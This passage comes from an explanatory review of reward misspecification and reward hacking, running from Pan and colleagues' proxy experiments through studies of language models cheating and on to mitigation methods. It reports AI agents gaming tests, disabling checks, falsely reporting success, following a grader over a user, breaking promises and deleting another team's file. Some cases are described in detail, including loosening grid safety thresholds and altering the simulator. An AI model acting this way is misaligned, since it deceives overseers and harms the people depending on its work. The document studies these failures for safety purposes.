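Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. An ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. They then made the programs more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

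| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
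| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid, a video game | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

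The traffic simulation that rewarded average speed is the clearest case. With a small network, the program let its car join the motorway from the slip road, which slowed the other cars a little, but with a larger network it stopped the car on the slip road. Cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those trying to join, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because some passengers were stuck. The reward was the same in both cases, but training the smaller networks had not produced this policy.

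In the COVID-19 simulation, the program sees daily test results and can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward counts health and the economy. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier in an outbreak, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did worse on the true reward, which also counts political damage, since people may object to strict rules while hospitals are still quiet.

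A public health official might reasonably prefer their policy, though. The glucose result raises the same difficulty. Its proxy measures a patient's risk of a dangerous episode, while the true reward is the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A richer patient might choose that treatment. In both cases, whether the policy is misaligned depends on whose objective the researchers called the true one.

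Four of the nine proxies did no harm. These were three of the four misweighted proxies and only one of the other five. This suggests that a proxy with roughly the right weights may be good enough more often than one that measures the wrong quantity, but nine cases are too few to rely on.

It is surprising that the ontological error in Riverraid was harmless. Players fly a plane and score mainly by destroying enemies, but the proxy rewarded the program for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their game scores also rose. However, some programs found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything.

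One of the harmless results also depends on how capability is measured. For the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to study misspecification, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. In most cases of hacking, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even over the behaviour of the fully trained program, so a positive correlation does not show that a proxy is safe to optimise. The correlation was negative only when speed replaced journey time. The abrupt changes also make testing harder, because results from smaller programs gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their choices with those of a trusted program, but every detector they report did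 little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in a much larger set of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward, then optimised it with increasing pressure. The true reward rose at first and later fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, but it suggests the pattern is common without being universal.

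Geometry helps explain why optimising a proxy can lower the intended objective. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. As in Baker's model of bonuses, the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and is zero when both rank all policies alike.

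For a simple two-dimensional example, suppose a tutor has ten hours a week to divide between teaching methods and rehearsal. An hour of teaching methods is worth 2 to the council and adds 1 mark, while an hour of rehearsal is worth 1 and adds 2 marks. The council pays the tutor by the mark. The directions that most increase value and marks, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are about 37 degrees apart.

| Stage | Hours of methods | Hours of rehearsal | Marks | Value to the council |
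|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All ten hours in use | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Highest marks | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The tutor first moves in the direction that raises marks fastest, adding two hours of rehearsal for every hour of methods. Both kinds of work help the council, so the value rises too. Once she has no hours left, she can raise marks only by replacing methods with rehearsal. This moves her along the edge of the shape, where raising marks lowers the value.

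A small change in the proxy can reverse the result. If an hour of methods added slightly more than 2 marks, the tutor would move the other way along the edge and finish with ten hours of methods, worth 20 to the council. In larger problems the path can meet many edges, and each one turns it further from its original direction. The intended objective is therefore more likely to fall as optimisation continues, and less likely to fall when the angle between the rewards is small.

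Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is no more than θ. Training should stop when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

In the example, the arrow (1, 2) has a length of about 2.24 and sin 37° is about 0.6, so the threshold is about 1.34. While the tutor has spare hours, marks rise by 2.24 per unit of distance, so she continues. Along the edge they rise by 0.71, which is below the threshold, so she stops when she reaches the edge, where her work is worth 14.

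The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle might begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss is reasonable where a fall would be dangerous, but plain optimisation would do better in many ordinary uses.

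The guarantee depends on a correct upper limit for the angle. If the council wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would drop to 0.58 and the tutor would continue to ten hours of rehearsal. A designer can estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive. Calculating how often a policy visits each situation is also difficult in large environments.

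*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for systems with a single setting that controls how strongly they favour outputs with a high proxy score. Under general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases. If the true reward rises and then starts to fall, a designer can therefore turn the setting back without missing a higher peak. But the designer needs some way to measure the true reward to detect the fall.

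### Catastrophe through competence

A fall in true reward may be trivial. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. People are worse off than if they had never switched the robot on, but the result is hardly a catastrophe. The paper measures how bad an outcome is by comparing its value with the value of what would happen without the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human wishes. The latter is usually far lower, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. The more of that accumulated benefit an agent undoes, the more catastrophic its performance is.

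In "Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe", Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with random settings will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward would do everything it could to maximise that reward, and the resulting world may be unrecognisable.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A highly capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise. The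 designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a perfect optimiser is to stay above a chosen safety threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ d/p.

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face. The quantity d grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The designer has to divide by p because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer needs something like a list of a million safe ones. A message can't carry more information than its length allows, so a large enough minimum would make a safe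 reward too long to write in practice.

Whether the minimum is that large depends on numbers nobody has measured. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value associated with optimising an arbitrary reward is 0.001. Then d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply.

Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome in their example is a complete record of what the coding agent will observe. But picking out some safe outcome can take much less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. Their conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among everything a very capable agent could bring about. That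 is plausible if most possible arrangements of the world would be useless to people, but it is an unproven assumption of the theorem.

The proof relies on several other assumptions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout.
- What people want is unrelated to which outcomes are reachable, although people have in fact built power grids and hospitals that make many good outcomes easier to reach.
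- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then finds the policy that maximises the proxy, with full knowledge of how the environment works.

The assumption that values are independent is the least realistic of these. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into clusters whose members share the same value. The minimum then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be just as small, using a special case in which similar outcomes are either all reachable or all out of reach. If a cluster were broad, such as every future in which the grid keeps running safely, a capable agent could probably reach at least one outcome in it almost every time. Dividing by p would then make little difference.

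The last assumption doesn't describe most current systems exactly. Developers usually stop training early and then leave the system's parameters fixed, so the system isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might behave as if it were.

Their remaining theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. The agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, and can move only a limited distance from them to optimise the proxy. If some of those starting policies turn out better than others, there is a proxy containing as little information as one likes, and a limit on how far the agent can move, that together produce a better result than no optimisation.

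A weak proxy can help in this way because it only has to influence the choice between policies that were already harmless. A stronger optimiser searches far beyond those policies for the highest score, and finds policies about which the proxy contains no useful information. In practice, designers can limit optimisation by penalising departures from a base policy or by stopping training early. The theorem guarantees that a suitable limit exists for some proxy, but not for every proxy a designer might write, and it gives no method for finding the limit without knowing the true reward.

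## Language models: unclear instructions and disregarded ones

The CoastRunners program could not learn that people wanted it to finish the race, because its training supplied only points. A language model reads its task in words and has learned from a great deal of writing about what people want, so it can often work out the intended objective. When a language model follows the literal wording of a task but doesn't do what was intended, the instructions may have been unclear, or the model may have understood what was wanted and disregarded it.

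Suppose three of the council's tutors rehearse old test questions with their pupils. Ann has read the contract, which pays for passes and doesn't mention rehearsal, and concludes that the council wants passes however she gets them. Ben believes that pupils who have memorised the answers have learned the mathematics. Cara knows the council would object but rehearses them anyway for the £300. A clause against rehearsal would stop Ann. Ben might obey the clause and still teach badly, and Cara would probably obey it only if breaking it cost her money.

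The same three explanations are possible when a language model does something unintended. Its instructions may have allowed the interpretation it acted on, it may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood the task and pursued a high score anyway.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Researchers can ask the model what the author wanted, make the wording clearer, or change what the model believes about the scoring. The results should differ depending on whether the model misunderstood the instructions or disregarded them.

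| Explanation | Asked what the author wanted | Given clearer wording | Led to believe the scoring has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text allowed it (Ann) | Gives the reading it acted on, or calls the text unclear | Changes its behaviour | Changes little, if the author's wishes are plainly the same |
| It misunderstood (Ben) | Gives a wrong answer | Changes only if the wording clears up the mistake | Changes little |
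| It went for the score (Cara) | Gives the right answer, if it is honest | Carries on, unless the wording also affects the score | Follows the new scoring |

Each test has a weakness. A model may not answer honestly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Clearer wording may also make a model expect somebody to check its work. News about the scoring is also evidence of what the author wants. For example, a tutor who hears that the council now pays extra for algebra will assume that the council values algebra.

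The explanations can also combine. A tutor who sees two readings of a contract may honestly think both are permissible and pick the one that pays better. To detect this in a model, researchers could keep the instructions ambiguous and reverse which reading earns more reward. A model that switches readings whenever the reward switches is using the ambiguity, even if it never breaks a rule.

### A chess test with two wordings

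Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, plays one game of chess against a very strong program. The instructions said that the test was of the model's "ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, instead of choosing moves itself. It won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

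Hoang doubted that this was cheating. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include any available tools. He added a definition of ability as what one can do through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra then played five games without the engine and lost all five.

He next looked for the smallest change that would work. He tried 41 wordings in three games each, then the five most promising in ten new games each. None explicitly prohibited the engine. When he replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in 1 game of 10, winning one and losing nine. With a linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in 3 of 10.

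The scoring stayed the same throughout, so a model optimising only for the stated score would have kept using the engine. Without it, Astra lost almost every game and scored nothing. The result favours the first explanation, but Astra may still pick the higher-scoring reading when it has a choice, or "your own reasoning" may have made it expect a check on its methods. Its silence about the engine looks a little suspicious, though the instructions didn't require it to report how it had chosen its moves.

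These are small samples from one task and one model. A result of 20 out of 20 games is compatible with a true rate of about 83 to 100 percent, and 1 out of 10 with a rate from under 1 to about 45 percent. The ranges don't overlap, so the wording almost certainly made a difference, but how much is uncertain. The final counts come from new games, so choosing the wordings for their success in the early games did not inflate Hoang's results.

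A reader, Brendan Long, replied that needing the right phrase is itself dangerous. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which one worked, but someone using a model for practical work has to know before asking that it will do what they mean. The objection is good, and it is compatible with Hoang's explanation. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player chooses the moves. A capable assistant that is unsure whether an engine is allowed could ask.

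### Principles that contradict each other

Ambiguity also affects the long documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. In 2025, researchers stress-tested several developers' written principles with more than 300,000 queries designed to make a model choose between legitimate values. They found that some principles contradicted each other and others were open to several interpretations.

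A developer might tell its model to assume that users mean well and also to protect people's privacy. If a user then asks how to read a teenager's messages, the model can follow the first principle by explaining how or the second by declining. Neither response disregards the instructions, so a grader who marks one of them wrong is relying on an unwritten ranking of the principles.

The researchers deliberately looked for difficult queries, so their results don't indicate how often ordinary requests run into a contradiction. But the results do weaken the common inference that a model is disobedient if it violates a principle. Before concluding this, a developer has to check that the principles, taken together, required the model to act differently.

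### Telling models not to cheat

If unclear wording caused most cheating, a plain prohibition should nearly end it. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested this in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). Each of 22 models attempted each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 attempts in all. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look up the solution. The third listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

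Under the first set, 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved cheating. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0 percent under the first set to 8.5 percent under the third. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more when told not to cheat.

Cheating fell by three quarters under the strictest wording, but reduced ambiguity may not explain the whole drop. That wording also changed the scoring, because a model that believed the warning had nothing to gain by cheating. Cara would also stop if the council refused to pay for rehearsed passes. The second set of instructions is a better test of ambiguity because it contains a prohibition but no threat, and models still cheated under it.

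The remaining 8.5 percent is hard to attribute to the wording. Some models may have misjudged whether an act was on the list, but a list of forbidden acts leaves much less room for misunderstanding than the word "ability" does.

A list can cover only the tricks its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable shortcuts in ordinary coding tasks and varies how much the instructions disclose about them. This can test whether a general instruction prevents cheating that its author did not foresee. Each shortcut leaves a recognisable trace, so no person or other model has to judge what counts as cheating.

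### A boat race on a grid

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on nine small grid games that other researchers had designed in 2017 to study AI safety. Some of the games have an observed reward, which is a proxy, and a hidden reward, which is the true reward and which the model doesn't see. In Boat Race, the model earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles on a circuit, but the designer wants it to complete laps. The game is a small version of CoastRunners, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made a similar mistake by stepping back and forth between two squares. It continued after noting in its written reasoning that it was oscillating.

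Çağatan and Zhao (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that they had deliberately withheld the aim of each game, partly to avoid reminding the models of published descriptions. A model may therefore have failed only because nobody had told it what to do. To test this, they told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, and compared it with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it acts.

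| Model and instructions | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, not told the aim | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Thinking, not told the aim | 48.42 | 24.07 |

Stating the aim helped the Instruct model substantially, but it still did worse than the Thinking model, which had inferred the aim without being told it. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem.

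Their figures also fit another conclusion. Stating the aim closed 31 of the 57 points between the two models, so the wording mattered a good deal, but the remaining gap looks more like a lack of skill than a preference for the score. A model that disregarded the aim to get more reward should earn plenty of it. The Instruct model earned less than the Thinking model on both measures, so on this evidence it resembles Ben more than Cara.

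Misunderstanding can also produce good behaviour. In another game, the hidden reward measures whether a model leaves a shutdown mechanism alone, and the Thinking model scored 41.27, close to the maximum. It had mistaken the square that triggers the shutdown for an object to collect, walked onto it and concluded that it had picked the object up. The score alone would suggest that the model had accepted shutdown.

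Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models settling early on nearby sources of reward and never trying the better route. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model has tried, so a model can fail this way without misreading or disregarding an instruction.

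### Models that describe the rule they break

Models that can state what they were supposed to do provide better evidence that instructions are being disregarded. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models which had cheated on programming tasks could say that their behaviour was not what users wanted. This made it hard to argue that cheating always came from misunderstanding the task, as it had with the boat.

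A model's answer given afterwards leaves some doubt, because the question may have prompted the model to consider what users want. Reasoning written before the act is more informative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Another agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, noted the deletion in its reasoning and reported that it had converted the tests. Severe cases of overstating success occurred in about 2 percent of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in another 2 percent or so.

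That percentage is low, but it comes from people's actual projects rather than tasks written to tempt a model. Written reasoning is limited evidence, however, because a model can act on a consideration without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't lead clearly to what it does. To establish that a model cheats because of the score, researchers need to change what it believes about the score and see whether its behaviour changes.

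### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic check on its code.

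Højmark and colleagues used further training to change the models' beliefs about the grader's preferences. They did not state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see, as some models did. Instead, they had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated a certain preference as an established fact. Training on these documents gave a model the belief without the task mentioning it.

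The documents could still mislead the researchers about why a model behaves as it does. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and then adopts it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, models regularly made this sort of inference.

Højmark and colleagues solved the problem by training two copies of each model on opposite beliefs. For one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then receive the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs with list comprehensions, the measure is

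R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't).

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative one means it follows the users'. If 80 percent of the first copy's programs contain list comprehensions and 30 percent of the second copy's do, the gap is +50 points. The researchers chose style choices like this one because neither option is better, so nothing else should make a model switch. When they averaged results across tasks, they converted each share R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a feature that already appears in 98 percent of programs can rise by at most 2 points.

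They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Training apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

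Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
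|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Both copies received the same task, so unclear wording can't explain this. Neither can a failure to understand what the developer wanted, because the first copy had learned that leadership preferred honesty, and its reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. In a separate example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the task showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request.

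This is strong evidence that some models understand what is wanted and pursue the score anyway. However, the snapshots had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that the public used or any model released since. Both copies of the earlier snapshot also broke fewer promises after the extra training, so the training documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured the grader, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

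They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. These preferences concerned matters such as loops and quotation marks, which have nothing to do with cheating, so learning to exploit tests may make a model attend more to graders in general.

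### Whether a trained model aims at reward

The o3 results bear on an older dispute about what reinforcement learning produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained systems will not, in general, aim at reward. On his account, reward only makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up, and none of this requires the robot to think about reward. If the robot later discovers a button that controls its reward, it may have no motive to press it and may even have a motive not to, since pressing it could retrain the robot to care about something other than rubbish.

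Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward, so a system that earns a lot of reward need not want it. If a program earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also favours programs that seek red objects. The program that ran past the coin to the end of the level had learned to seek the end of the level, which had always accompanied reward in training. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

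If Turner is right, "it went for the score" can describe two kinds of model. One kind has acquired a habit that used to earn reward, such as making tests pass by any means. GPT-4o's flattery may have been such a habit. The other kind works out what its current grader rewards and produces that. When the grader's criteria change, the second kind changes its behaviour as soon as it finds out, while the first keeps its habit until further training removes it. The experiment with paired copies detects the second kind. Højmark and colleagues adopt Turner's distinction and don't count a model as reward-seeking merely because it reliably earns reward.

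Turner's argument refutes the idea that every system trained on reward must end up wanting it. It is less reassuring about current language models, partly because of exceptions he himself allows. He thinks a system is most likely to become focused on reward if thoughts about reward already influence its decisions, because training will then strengthen them. He also notes that a broad mixture of tasks may reinforce such thoughts, since they help with every task while any particular skill helps with only a few. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a model like o3. It has read about graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts, and its training tasks may have little in common except that they are scored. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models, and he later limited the essay to one family of training algorithms.

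There are also possibilities between the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take closely related motives just as seriously. For example, a model might want its grader's approval for its own sake, or only so that its developers don't modify it. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives because models with either one behave alike while a grader is present, though they could behave very differently once the grader is gone.

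### When cheating is allowed

What a model learns from cheating also depends on what it has been told about cheating. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that they had taught about ways to cheat and then trained on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model began to cheat, it also behaved worse on all six tests for other kinds of misconduct. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was permitted, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct did not appear.

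The scoring and the rewarded behaviour were the same in both cases. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats while believing cheating is wrong learns something general about how much such rules matter, whereas a model with permission learns only that cheating is fine in this setting. If the council had asked Cara to find weaknesses in its exam, rehearsing the old questions would have been part of her job.

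Unclear instructions can cause harm beyond their own task. If a developer's tasks reward something that its instructions seem to forbid, training may teach the model to disregard instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe permitting the rewarded behaviour as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which doing so still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

### Gray Swan's results in December 2026

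The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

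At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older Google model, had a cheating rate of 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Individual rates are uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, is 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, so frequent cheating is not inevitable in a capable model.

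It is less clear whether the scenarios test ambiguity or disregard. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Tampering is the clearest case of disregard, since hardly any task could be read as inviting it. Crossing a boundary is disregard if someone stated the boundary. Whether an action undermines a goal often depends on something the task's author left unsaid.

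In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If it had been told to leave such files alone, it disregarded its instructions. If it had been told only to free up space, it harmed something its instructions didn't mention, as the box-carrying robot did with the vase. If it never checked whether anyone was using the file, it may have been careless. The other team loses its file in every case, so a company choosing an agent can reasonably use the overall rate of such failures. A developer trying to lower that rate needs to know which of these happened, and could find out by running each scenario with and without the rule spelled out.

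An average can also hide a failure specific to one task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one of 25 scenarios, and never in the others, would score 0.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model with the lowest rate, used the chess engine in every game until Hoang changed the wording.

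## Methods for narrowing the gap between reward and goal

Hoang changed how a model played chess by defining one term in its instructions. This method works when the person writing the instructions knows which words are causing the problem. Writers often don't know what they have left out, so researchers have also looked for ways to make an incomplete reward less harmful.

### Treating the reward as evidence

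Suppose an engineer programs a robot to cross open country to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. The robot later comes to a field of lava, which she never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and interpret it in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

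The method has four steps:

1. The robot starts with many candidate true rewards and a prior probability for each.
2. For each candidate, it asks how likely Alice would have been to write her reward if that candidate were what she wanted. It assumes that this probability is proportional to e^(βV). V is the value, under the candidate, of the behaviour that her written reward produces in the places she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.
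3. It combines these probabilities with the priors by Bayes' rule.
4. It chooses the route with the best worst case among the candidates that remain plausible.

If Alice had preferred grass to dirt, her reward would have been a mistake, so the robot becomes fairly confident that she didn't. But the places she had in mind contain no lava, so her reward produces the same behaviour there whether she hates lava or likes it, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it.

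Suppose each square of dirt scores −1, and every square of lava has the same unknown score, equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A direct route crosses six squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses twelve squares of dirt and scores −12. The direct route scores −26, −6 or 14, an average of −6, so a robot that maximised the average would drive across the lava. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −26 and −12, and takes the detour.

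In simulated grids, robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed about what was a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, lava had no label and the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but every approach did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

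This method depends on a good model of the designer. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice considered lava, it will infer from the missing penalty that she doesn't object to it. If β is too high, it will treat her careless choices as deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make simple, independent errors, although people may well make the same mistake repeatedly. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they did not test the method on rewards written by people.

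Caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward from the set. They tested this method with people.

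### Training for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from a base policy. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation r with a given proxy on the base policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues train the program to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards would be worst for it.

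Let G be the program's gain on the proxy and D its distance from the base policy, both measured as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The smallest possible gain in true reward is then

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − G²).

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that carries over to the true reward. The second is the largest possible loss from the part of the true reward that is unrelated to the proxy. It contains D² − G² because some of the distance was used to raise the proxy, and only the rest can cause that loss. With r = 0.8, D = 0.5 and G = 0.45, the program must gain at least 0.23 in true reward, whereas the earlier bound guaranteed 0.19.

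Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty in the same five simulated settings. In this table, the base policy scores zero, and higher scores are better.

| Setting | True reward, penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst-case reward, penalty | Worst-case reward, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
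| Insulin doses | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five settings, which is what it optimises, but it earned less true reward in three of them. The improvements in the other two may have little to do with planning for the worst. Both methods need a neural network to estimate how far the program has moved from the base policy. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly and kept the older penalty, true reward rose to 1.2 in the pandemic setting and 6,300 in the insulin setting, almost the same as with worst-case training.

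A designer who knows which quantities matter, but not their weights, can rule out many far-fetched rewards by listing those quantities. In the pandemic setting, a version of the method that used such a list earned a true reward of 3.7. Its worst-case score was 0.65 when the possible rewards included only the listed quantities, but fell to −0.17 when they also included political cost.

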